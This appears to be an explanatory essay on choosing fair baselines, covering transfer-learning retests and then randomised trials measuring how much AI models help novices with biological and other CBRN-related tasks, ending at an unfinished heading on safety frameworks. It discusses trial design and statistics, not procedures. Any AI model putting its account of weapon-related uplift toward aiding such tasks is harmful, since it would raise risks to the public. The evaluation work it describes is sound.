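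But they used a single learning rate, 0.001, for almost every transformer they trained. When they unfroze the whole pre-trained network at that rate, its accuracy fell from 68.2% to 32.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.6% to 21.0% on the pixel task. They acknowledged that keeping the same rate was suboptimal, but the result still made freezing look like the better way to use a pre-trained model.

### What tuning the learning rate changed

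Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, repeated the four tasks with a 12-layer GPT-2. They tested both pre-trained and random starting weights, either freezing the main layers or training the whole network. For each combination, they tried learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01, chose the best on separate validation data and averaged three runs.

| Version | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 by pixel |
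|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random | 38.9% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Frozen, pre-trained | 46.1% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| Fully trained, random (scratch control) | 57.6% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Fully trained, pre-trained | 56.3% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% |

In the retest by Rothermel and colleagues, the frozen pre-trained model scored below the control trained from scratch on all four tasks, by 11.5 points on both ListOps and CIFAR-10. The fully fine-tuned pre-trained model reached 77.7% on CIFAR-10, where Lu and colleagues had obtained 32.9%. The original learning rate of 0.001 was just below the level where the performance of fully trained networks collapsed. On the pixel task, any of the lower rates that Rothermel and colleagues tried would have reversed the original ranking.

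Comparing the four versions tests three easily confused claims separately. One is that pre-training on text leaves something useful in the frozen weights. This claim held up, because the frozen pre-trained model beat the frozen random one on every task. Its lead on the pixel task was 10.5 points, compared with 2.5 in the original experiments.

Another claim is that frozen weights can replace training on the new task. This failed on all four tasks, although only narrowly on MNIST.

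The remaining claim is that pre-training on text improves the final result when the whole network is trained. The pre-trained model beat the control trained from scratch by 5.8 points on the pixel task and 0.3 on MNIST. Rothermel and colleagues reasonably describe the other two tasks as matches, though the pre-trained model averaged 1.3 points lower on ListOps.

Pre-training also affected training speed. On the pixel task, the fully fine-tuned pre-trained model needed 53,000 updates to reach the frozen model's best accuracy, while the control trained from scratch needed 180,000. On ListOps the pre-trained model was slower, needing 190,000 updates compared with 100,000 for the control.

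Tuning does not explain every difference between the two studies. The original ListOps code cut off sequences after 512 symbols, although some had 2,000, and dropped the closing brackets. This made the long problems impossible to solve, so the two studies' ListOps scores are not comparable. Rothermel and colleagues also set aside 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for validation, which may be why the frozen model's score on CIFAR-10 fell slightly.

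They did not retest the protein-classification task, on which the frozen model had scored 12.7% and a transformer trained from scratch in another paper had scored 9%. This was the only task for which Lu and colleagues had tuned the frozen model's learning rate. An older type of network trained from scratch scored 12%, so the evidence for transfer to proteins is weak.

The retest also does not show that full fine-tuning is always best, because it compared only frozen and fully trainable networks. Lu and colleagues had also tested a version in which they trained the feedforward layers and the last attention layer but froze the other attention layers. It scored 80.0% on CIFAR-10, higher than anything in the retest. The comparison is loose, since their code had no separate validation set and they used more training images than the retest did.

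The paper's conference version, *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (Lu, Grover and colleagues, 2022), kept the claim of comparable performance and did not cite the retest. It used the same learning rate for the scratch control, varied only the number of layers and ran each experiment once. But it added that freezing was meant to highlight what the language model already contained, not to get the best performance. The retest supports that narrower claim, for which the frozen random network is the right control.

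### Tuning one transfer method more than another

Uneven tuning can also distort a comparison between two ways of using the same pre-trained model. In ordinary fine-tuning, pre-training supplies only the starting weights. In 2022, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues proposed that it should also supply an informative prior, which penalises weights that move too far from values pre-training made plausible. They reported 73% accuracy for their method with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, compared with 64% for ordinary fine-tuning.

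*Transfer Learning with Informative Priors* tuned each method separately at every dataset size and got 83.5% with informative priors and 80.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. Both scores were higher than in the original test, and the gap between them shrank from 9 points to 2.6. Another research group had also reached about 80% with ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers who ran the retest think better tuning is the most likely reason for the change, but they also corrected errors in the original code and could not reproduce every step of the original procedure.

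The benefit was much larger for recognising types of aircraft. With 1,000 images, ordinary fine-tuning scored 40.6% and the informative prior scored 50.9%. A simpler prior from 2006, which penalises movement equally in all directions, scored 51.3%, so the informative prior's extra complexity did not improve the score in that test. With 5,000 images, ordinary fine-tuning scored 85.7% and the informative prior scored 84.2%. The retest had no control trained from scratch, so these results don't measure the total gain from pre-training.

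### Stopping the control too early

For years, developers of object detectors started from networks pre-trained on ImageNet because networks trained from scratch seemed to do worse. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, suspected that researchers were stopping the from-scratch control runs too soon. They trained detectors on COCO, a collection of about 118,000 photographs with labelled objects, and measured average precision, which rewards both finding objects and locating them accurately.

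| Training updates on COCO | Scratch | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 |
| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| 450,000 | 40.7 | 40.9 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |

At 180,000 updates, a typical length for fine-tuning, pre-training seems to add 3.5 points. By 540,000 updates, the difference has disappeared. Kaiming He and colleagues kept the settings that other researchers had chosen for pre-trained networks, so the settings were not tuned to favor the control trained from scratch.

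They did have to change batch normalisation in both arms. This part of the network rescales values using averages over the images it is currently processing. Detectors use large images, so only a few fit in memory and the averages are unreliable. A pre-trained network can reuse averages from its earlier training, but a network that starts from random weights has none. The standard recipe would therefore have been unfair to the control, even if used for both arms.

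Giving the scratch control three times as many updates on COCO roughly made up for the pre-trained network's earlier training on 1.28 million ImageNet images, about 100 times each. COCO images are much larger, so pixels are a better measure of training data than image counts. The pre-trained network processed about 9.4 trillion pixels in total and the scratch control about 9.1 trillion.

Pre-training still saved time for anyone who could download the network, and it helped when labelled images were scarce. The table gives the best average precision for smaller training sets, with settings chosen for the pre-trained network.

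| COCO training images | Scratch | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

The type of pre-training matters too. Pre-training on ImageNet teaches a network to name what is in a picture but not to locate it precisely. On a task that required locating points on the human body, such as joints, a network trained from scratch matched the pre-trained one without any extra training. *Rethinking Training from Scratch for Object Detection*, a 2021 follow-up, tried pre-training on the detection data itself. It reports that this beat ImageNet pre-training by 1.8 points on a short training schedule, and that the pre-training stage took about 91% less computing time. So ordinary training from scratch was not the best option, even though it could match ImageNet pre-training.

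### Leaving out a simpler method

In *Transfusion* (2019), Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues examined the common practice of using networks pretrained on ImageNet to diagnose disease from medical images. As controls, they trained the standard networks from scratch. They also designed much smaller networks, called CBR. One task was to find diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The scores are AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one, so random guessing scores 50%.

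| Network | Parameters | Scratch, full data | Pre-trained, full data | Scratch, 5,000 images | Pre-trained, 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 million | 96.4% | 96.7% | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| CBR-LargeT | 8.5 million | 96.2% | 96.2% | 93.6% | 93.9% |
| CBR-LargeW | 8.4 million | 95.8% | 95.8% | 93.6% | 93.7% |

With the full dataset of about 200,000 images, pre-training added 0.3 points to the standard ResNet-50 and nothing to the smaller networks. With 5,000 images, it added 2.4 points to ResNet-50, but a smaller network without pre-training scored 93.6%, only one point below the pre-trained ResNet-50. Much of the 2.4-point gain therefore came from compensating for a network that was too large for the data. A researcher who tested only ResNet-50 would have attributed the whole gain to ImageNet.

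Raghu and colleagues concluded that transfer offered little benefit even with very little data, but that conclusion is too strong for ResNet-50. In their chest X-ray tests, pre-training raised the smallest CBR network's score for detecting fluid in the lungs from 84.9% to 89.8%, but lowered its score for detecting collapsed lung tissue from 80.8% to 80.0%.

*CheXtransfer* (2021) tested 16 network designs on chest X-rays and found that ImageNet pre-training improved 12 of them. It confirmed that pre-training did not help the two standard networks from the earlier study, and two others did not benefit either. The overall gain was statistically significant. The scale of pre-training may also matter. *Transfer Learning for Retinal Vascular Disease Detection* (2022) describes a study that increased pre-training from 1.3 million to 300 million images and the networks from 24 million to 380 million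 parameters. Larger networks and larger pre-training datasets were key to benefiting from ordinary photographs.

Robot control had a similar gap in its baselines. Hansen and colleagues trained a shallow network from scratch using data augmentation, which makes small random changes to the training images. The network was competitive with frozen pre-trained vision models, but fine-tuning those models improved their results. As with GPT-2, a poor result from a frozen model did not mean that its pre-training was useless.

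### Removing the pre-trained part

A system can contain a pre-trained model and perform well without the model contributing anything. Tan, Merrill and colleagues tested for this in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024). They removed the language model from three published forecasting methods, or replaced it with a basic attention layer. Accuracy improved in most cases and did not get worse in the others. Versions that kept the language model's architecture but started from random weights did as well as the pre-trained ones, and pre-training didn't help when training data was scarce.

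The original forecasts could still have been good, but the ablation (removing one component to measure its effect) shows that other parts of the system, such as how it divided a series into segments, could account for the results. This evidence covers three methods of adapting language models to forecasting and does not rule out transfer from a model pre-trained on time series.

An ablation can also test which property of the pre-trained weights is useful. Lu and colleagues replaced GPT-2's frozen weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread in each layer. This preserved the scale of the weights but erased their learned values. These random weights recovered 3.1 of the 4.1 points that pre-training had added over an ordinary random network on ListOps, and 5.5 of 6.3 points on MNIST. But they did worse than ordinary random weights on both CIFAR-10 tasks, so scale can't explain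 all of the benefit.

Raghu and colleagues found a similar effect in medical imaging, where reusing only the scale of the pre-trained weights made training much faster. Comparing pre-trained weights with ordinary random weights therefore measures the whole effect of pre-training, some of which may be achievable without pre-training data.

### What Gato's scores support

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Zolna and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepMind's Gato, a single network trained to imitate experts on 604 simulated control tasks and to process text and images. The paper reports control scores as a percentage of the expert's performance, with random play at 0. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 tasks.

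Gato had trained on these tasks, so the scores show that one network can learn many skills, which was a substantial result. They don't show that learning one task helped with another. Testing that would require comparing Gato with separate networks, each trained on a single task with the same data Gato had for it. If the separate networks did just as well, Gato would have combined many skills without transfer between them.

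The random floor also makes some scores hard to interpret. In Atari Tennis, doing nothing beats random play by 24 points, so an idle agent would score 50% of the performance of an expert who wins by 24.

A separate experiment did test transfer. The researchers withheld four tasks from pre-training, then fine-tuned Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each. They compared it with a version trained from scratch, a version pre-trained only on tasks from the same family, and a version pre-trained without any control tasks. Pre-training helped on some tasks, but in Atari Boxing the pre-trained versions had no advantage over the one trained from scratch.

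This experiment supports only the claim that earlier training can reduce the number of demonstrations needed for some new tasks. Four tasks are too few to establish general transfer across games, robots and language. The control trained from scratch was also a large transformer with very little data, and Raghu and colleagues' ResNet-50 did poorly under similar conditions. A smaller network would have been a useful additional baseline.

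### Robot tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer robot studies have included several of the missing controls. In 2025, the Toyota researchers compared pre-trained models with models trained from scratch, varying both the amount of data and the test conditions. Pre-training would have looked much less useful if they had tested only the familiar tasks under normal conditions.

*EgoScale* (2026) included both a control trained from scratch and an ablation of its training stages, which showed that the human demonstrations were useful on their own. The original time-series studies lacked this kind of evidence. The result supports transfer from human hands to robot hands, which are much more alike than text and images.

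### Whether the retests were fair

A retester can also choose a baseline to get a particular result. If they try enough settings for the scratch control, it may win by luck or because it received far more tuning than the pre-trained model. Rothermel and colleagues guarded against this by giving all four versions the same range of learning rates and choosing between them on validation data. Kaiming He and colleagues went further on small datasets by choosing settings to suit the pre-trained network. When they also tuned the scratch control trained on 1,000 images, its score rose from 3.5 to 5.4, still well below the pre-trained network's 9.9.

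The objection is stronger as a practical point. Tuning takes time and computation, and a method that works with default settings is valuable to someone who can make only one attempt. At a learning rate of 0.001, freezing GPT-2 was better than fine-tuning all of it. Lu and colleagues' results could have supported a claim about robustness to that setting, but not one about how well each method can perform. Reporting the best score after one, ten and 100 attempts at tuning would let readers judge both.

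Another objection is that retests often use so much target data that no method could show a gain. The main result of He and colleagues depends on the amount of target data, since pre-training and training from scratch tied on 10,000 or more COCO images but not on 3,500. Atanov and colleagues recommend testing a range of dataset sizes, from one where a model trained from scratch barely beats a blind guess to one where it approaches the best achievable result. A gain that disappears on the largest datasets is still real on smaller ones, which many medical and robotic applications rely on.

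Plentiful data does not always remove the gain. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 tests on brain recordings, pre-training helped most with all the labelled data. The number of examples also doesn't reliably show whether data is plentiful. On PASCAL VOC, another detection dataset, He and colleagues had 15,000 training images, more than the 10,000 that were enough for a tie on COCO. The pre-trained network still scored 82.7 to the scratch control's 77.6, even though the control had eight times as many updates. He and colleagues suspect this is because VOC images have fewer labelled objects, an average of 2.3 compared with about seven in COCO.

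## Control groups in studies of AI help with dangerous tasks

Human uplift studies need a control group to show what people achieve without the AI model under test, just as a scratch control shows what a model achieves without its earlier training. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, describe these studies as randomised trials, or similar experiments, that compare how people perform with access to a language model with how they would have performed otherwise. The name "uplift" is slightly misleading, because some of these studies find no improvement. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the model, so the two groups should otherwise be alike on average.

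A model's score alone can't replace a comparison between people working with and without the model. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That score doesn't show how many novices would succeed in a laboratory with or without o3. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI has used "uplift" for improvements between model versions, a different quantity that involves no people.

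### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together model a virology workflow, using non-pathogenic materials. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence, and the researchers preregistered completion of all three as the main outcome.

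The study randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group. The AI group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The control group had only the internet, and network and device filters blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. People in the control group could read discussion forums but not post, and they could not use email or messaging. Assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

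Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 controls (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap, in cell culture (68.8% for the AI group and 55.3% for controls), was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059).

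Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the cell-culture rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference became significant. This analysis deserves less weight because attendance came after random assignment and the AI could have influenced it. Hong and colleagues rightly treat the comparison of everyone they assigned as the main one.

The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability of any benefit. But they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the registered comparison. Partial progress followed a similar pattern, with 21 of 22 intermediate steps reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the control group.

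### What nine successes can show

Only nine people in the trial completed the core sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At those rates, 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%.

With so few successes, the trial was likely to detect only a very large effect. Given five successes among the controls, the AI group would have needed 13, a rate of about 17%, for the difference to be statistically significant. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%. The trial found no significant difference, but this does not show that AI provided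 no uplift.

The trial is more informative about the controls. Five of the 76 controls succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 14% and excludes the 18.8% that the researchers had planned for. In a post for METR, a co-author of the trial says that novices' ability without AI had been a major point of disagreement, and counts this baseline among the trial's main results. The baseline will make it easier to interpret a later trial that finds a gain of 15 percentage points.

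A task can also be too easy for a control group. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which volunteers without AI mostly completed the procedure, which left little room for AI to improve on them. The paper recommends adding obstacles that are hard to get past without help, such as a time limit. But a trial with an added obstacle measures uplift only for people who face that obstacle.

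### Novices on computer-based tasks

A trial with similar models found a much larger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices questions and programming problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The control group used ordinary web search with AI summaries turned off.

Ten participants without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. In this within-subjects design, each person serves as their own control, so differences in ability largely cancel out. However, what a participant learns from the AI on one task could help on the next task without it. Another 47 participants, with science or engineering backgrounds, took the programming and long-form tasks. Each worked either with AI or without it, which prevents this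 carry-over but leaves differences in ability between the groups.

Overall accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues report this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The accuracies themselves differ by a factor of about 3.5, or about 12 percentage points. The table gives mean scores on four of the tasks.

| Task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
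| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 |
| ABC-Bench, one programming task | 0.167 | 0.778 |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 |

Long-Form Virology was the only one of the eight benchmarks without a gain. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because they gave both groups the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. If they are right, the uplift on that task depended as much on what the control group was given as on the model. But they also accidentally omitted part of the participants' instructions for this benchmark, and some models refused to help, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

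### Why the two trials can disagree

The tasks more likely explain the difference than the models do, since both trials used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. On a written question, a participant can copy the model's correct answer without understanding it. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422. In a laboratory, a person still has to carry out the model's instructions, even when they are correct. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which fits the idea that they needed to see how things are done.

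The studies also used different outcomes. Zhang and colleagues averaged scores over many separate questions, while Hong and colleagues' main outcome required success on three long tasks, so someone who got much further with AI but failed at the last step still counted as a failure. Both results could therefore be right. AI may help novices a great deal with information and somewhat with early laboratory steps, without enabling many of them to finish the tasks.

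*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratories. It recommends measuring information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately, which would show where AI stops helping.

Neither trial shows how much a determined attacker would gain from AI. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But 40% of their AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and more practised users might have benefited more from the same models. The researchers caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

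### Trials by RAND and AI developers

The earlier controlled studies tested written plans and answers. In 2024, the research organisation RAND compared 15 teams planning a biological attack, some with language models from summer 2023 and some without. The same year, OpenAI tested 100 people on research tasks related to biological threats, with 25 in each condition. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists the ratio of scores with AI to scores without it as 0.94 for RAND and 1.15 for OpenAI, neither statistically significant. These results are out of date because the models were much weaker than current ones.

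Anthropic has reported trials in its system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without the model, and assessors scored the plans. Vaccaro and colleagues list these ratios:

| System card | Model | Ratio to controls | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1 | Yes |
| Claude 4 | Claude Opus 4 | 2.5 | Yes |
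| Claude 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | No |
| Claude 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | No |

Their list has no acquisition-planning trial for a later model. The Claude Opus 4.5 card, from November 2025, covers a different task, reconstructing a virus, and reports ratios of 1.97 for that model, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.5 therefore did better than Opus 4 on the only task tested with both, and comparing its 1.97 with the 2.5 from acquisition planning would wrongly suggest that the newer model helps less.

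Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was 2.1 in one trial and 1.5 in the next, although the type of task was the same. Different participants, assessors or test conditions could have caused the change, and so could chance. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sample sizes for these trials, so readers can't judge how much of the change is due to chance. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to place Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3.

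### Ratio and difference

Uplift can be a ratio or a difference, and the two can rank the same results in opposite orders.

| Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference | Extra successes in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 3 | 2 points | 20 |
| 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 20 points | 200 |

Both measures lead to the same number of extra successes if the number of attempts stays the same:

extra successes = attempts × difference = successes without AI × (ratio − 1)

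The better measure therefore depends on what else an analyst knows. Common crimes with limited damage, such as online fraud, involve many attempts, and an analyst can estimate how many. The difference then gives the extra harm directly, and the second row of the table is the worse one.

For a rare catastrophe, such as a lone novice attempting a biological attack, hardly anyone knows the number of attempts. An analyst may still have an estimate of the existing risk, and a ratio of 3 means that this risk triples. If one success could kill thousands of people, the first row may be the more alarming of the two. The ratio also carries over to the real world more plausibly than the percentage-point gain does, because real tasks are usually harder than trial tasks, and a gain of 20 points is impossible where almost everyone fails even with help.

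A ratio can understate the risk from states and well-funded groups. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that these groups may gain proportionally less because they are already capable, but that even a modest improvement could matter more when they can combine it with specialists and advanced equipment.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring harmful uplift mainly by the ratio of the AI-assisted group's average score to the control group's. One weakness of this ratio as a general standard is that a high control score limits it when scores have a maximum. They give a ratio of 5 as an example of an effect large enough to cause concern, but no model could reach it if the controls averaged more than 20% of the maximum. Claude Opus 4's ratio of 2.5 implies that the controls averaged at most 40% of the available marks, if the scores had an upper limit.

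At the other extreme, the ratio is infinite when no control succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues would take this as a sign that the model has made something newly possible, and would give it the highest scrutiny. That is sensible if many people in the AI group succeed. But if none of 76 controls succeeds, the true success rate without AI could still be as high as about 4%, so a single success in the AI group would be no evidence of a new ability.

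Rare successes also take large trials to study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60%, a trial needs about 95 people per group. For a rise from 1% to 3%, it needs about 770 per group, which in total is ten times as many people as Hong and colleagues had. If a report gives both success rates and the number of people in each group, readers can calculate either measure and its uncertainty.

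### Hidden AI use

A control group is useful only if its members work without the model. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), an experiment outside biology, estimated that 13% of its controls had used AI anyway. The researchers found direct evidence of AI use for 6% and inferred the other 7% from abrupt jumps in word count among people who had left the experiment's page.

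If people in the control group secretly use AI, a helpful model looks less helpful than it is. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 5% to 15%, and everyone in the AI group uses it. If 13% of the control group uses it too, that group's success rate rises to 6.3%. The difference between the groups falls from 10 percentage points to 8.7, and the ratio of their success rates falls from 3 to 2.4. If half the control group uses it, the ratio falls to 1.5.

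Hong and colleagues asked the controls at the end of their trial whether they had used AI. Four of the 76 said they had occasionally used it for study assistance, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Others may have hidden their use, but hidden use would have to be far more common than reported use to conceal a large effect. Zhang and colleagues logged AI use on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. They argue that most participants on the written tasks had little reason to cheat, since they worked in person for an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers.

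Search engines now put AI answers above the ordinary results, so people in a control group can use AI without meaning to. Both trials removed these answers, so their control groups represent people without AI rather than people with the tools the public normally has. (Safety frameworks separately disagree about which year's tools should count as "without AI".) No filter can remove every web page written with AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* accepts that evaluators usually can't prevent every form of contamination and asks them to report the precautions they took.

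### Unequal training and motivation

If only the AI group takes a training course, and the course also teaches people to plan experiments, part of the uplift may come from the course rather than the model. Hong and colleagues avoided this by giving everyone the same four hours of training before randomly assigning them to groups. Training everyone is better than training no one, because results from untrained users may understate what a model makes possible. Most of the specialists interviewed for *STREAM* thought that participants in safety tests should be trained or already familiar with AI.

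Participants know which group they are in, because there is no placebo for a chatbot. Controls who know they lack AI may give up, which exaggerates uplift, or try harder to prove they don't need AI, which understates it. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the controls became more convinced over time that AI would have helped them, while the AI group became less convinced that it had. Yet both groups reported similar effort and frustration, which is some evidence that disappointment did not drive the result.

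Uneven dropout is easier to measure. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) excluded people who could not solve basic fraction problems, but participants in the AI group could use the AI to pass this check. The final sample had 185 people in the AI group and 120 controls, and the controls who left may have been the weaker ones. In an uplift study, this would make the controls look too capable and understate how much the model helps. In Hong and colleagues' study, 64 people in each group met the attendance requirement.

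### People who refuse to work without AI

Some people now decline to join a control group. METR had this problem when it repeated a trial of AI help for experienced software developers. The developers proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. In the original trial, from early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In the repeat, which began in August 2025, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but the confidence intervals for both estimates included zero.

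METR (2026) considers these new estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The developers and tasks that AI would have helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed.

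Studies of dangerous tasks are less affected by this, because researchers choose the tasks and can recruit novices who have no established way of working with AI in a laboratory. But a trial that accepts only people willing to spend weeks without AI may exclude the most skilled AI users, who are also the most likely to reveal what a model can do. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop participants from holding work back, but would not bring in people who refuse to take part.

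### A design with three groups

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested a pre-release model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) planning tasks. The 527 participants had limited scientific training and wrote plans in response to fictional scenarios. Nobody carried out any part of a plan. Experts scored the plans without knowing whether the writer had used the model.

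| Group | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Plans without the model | Revises the plan with the model |
| Control only | Plans without the model | Absent |
| Treatment only | Plans with the model | Absent |

This design measures two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is the model's benefit to someone starting from nothing, measured by comparing the treatment-only plans with all the plans from people working without the model on day 1. Revisionist uplift is the benefit to someone who already has a plan, measured by comparing the crossover group's revised plans with its originals. An ordinary two-group trial would not measure revisionist uplift. In at least one domain, the two effects were statistically significant in opposite directions.

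However, nobody revised a plan without the model, so the crossover group's improvement includes any gain from the second day of work itself. The researchers could have subtracted that gain if the control-only group had also returned to revise its plans, using only the internet.

Gupta and colleagues decided before the study that they would count the model as providing material uplift in a domain if at least one measure improved by 10% or more of its range, and the improvement was statistically significant, for both kinds of uplift. Only the radiological domain met this standard. Amazon's developers then added safeguards, and a repeat test no longer found uplift above the thresholds.

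The results also show why judging the model's output is not enough to establish uplift. Experts rated the instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the model-assisted chemical plans and 68% of the radiological ones, but the chemical domain showed no material uplift under the rule.

Whether the rule is too strict or not strict enough depends on whether it is worse to miss a dangerous model or to flag a safe one. Because the rule requires both kinds of uplift, a model could greatly help people starting from nothing and still pass. Gupta and colleagues also applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each measure when a study tests many. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* goes further and sets a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05.

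Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so safety tests should use lenient statistical corrections and have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would cause concern. Their argument is stronger than the case for strict corrections when a developer wants to use a trial as evidence of safety. A strict threshold reduces false alarms, but it also makes a small trial more likely to miss a real effect. They add that a claim of safety needs a test showing that the effect is below a stated limit. For example, Hong and colleagues' main comparison could support a claim that AI did not triple the success rate, but it could not rule out a doubling.

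### Forecasting uplift from benchmark scores

Trials are slow compared with model releases. Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating uplift for new models from their benchmark scores instead:

uplift = β₁ × score on benchmark 1 + β₂ × score on benchmark 2 + …

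Researchers would fit the weights, β, to past trials. They could then calculate a forecast for each new model with little effort and save human trials for spot checks and for models whose forecast crosses a set limit. This approach would also give them a reason to build benchmarks that predict what people can do.

Nobody has fitted this formula yet, and there is little data to fit it to. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues contains nine uplift ratios, from five studies and four kinds of task. With several benchmarks in the formula, many different sets of weights could fit those nine ratios equally well.

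The formula contains only facts about the model, but uplift also depends on the task, the users and the control group, and more trials would not fix this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's benchmark scores did not change between Anthropic's two acquisition-planning trials, but its uplift ratio was 2.1 in one and 1.5 in the other. Models of the same generation more than tripled novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks but had no detectable effect on completion of the core laboratory sequence. A separate formula for each kind of task and user would help, but each would need its own set of trials.

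If only a high forecast leads to a trial, a forecast that is too low is also hard to discover. The post for METR suggests running in-depth trials about twice a year, whatever the benchmarks predict, and using the results to check the benchmark tests run in between. That schedule leaves months in which a model's real uplift is unknown, so the post limits the idea to releases that a developer can still restrict afterwards, which rules out models whose weights anyone can download.

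## Fixed-date and moving baselines in safety frameworks

A control group works without the model under test, but evaluators must decide which other tools it may use. Developers face the same choice in their safety frameworks, the documents that define which capabilities would require extra safeguards. They can compare a new model with the tools available in a stated year, which is a fixed-date baseline, or with the tools and models that exist at the time of the test, which is a moving baseline.

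Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 4% with the best AI models of 2023, and 8% with a rival's model that is already on sale. A new model raises the chance to 9%.

| Baseline | Success with baseline tools | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 2% | 4.5 | 7 points |
| AI models of 2023 | 4% | 2.25 | 5 points |
| Rival's current model | 8% | 1.13 | 1 point |

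A developer that adds safeguards whenever a model at least doubles novices' success rate would add them under either fixed-date baseline but not under the moving one, even though the model's users succeed 9% of the time in all three cases.

### Baselines in the developers' frameworks

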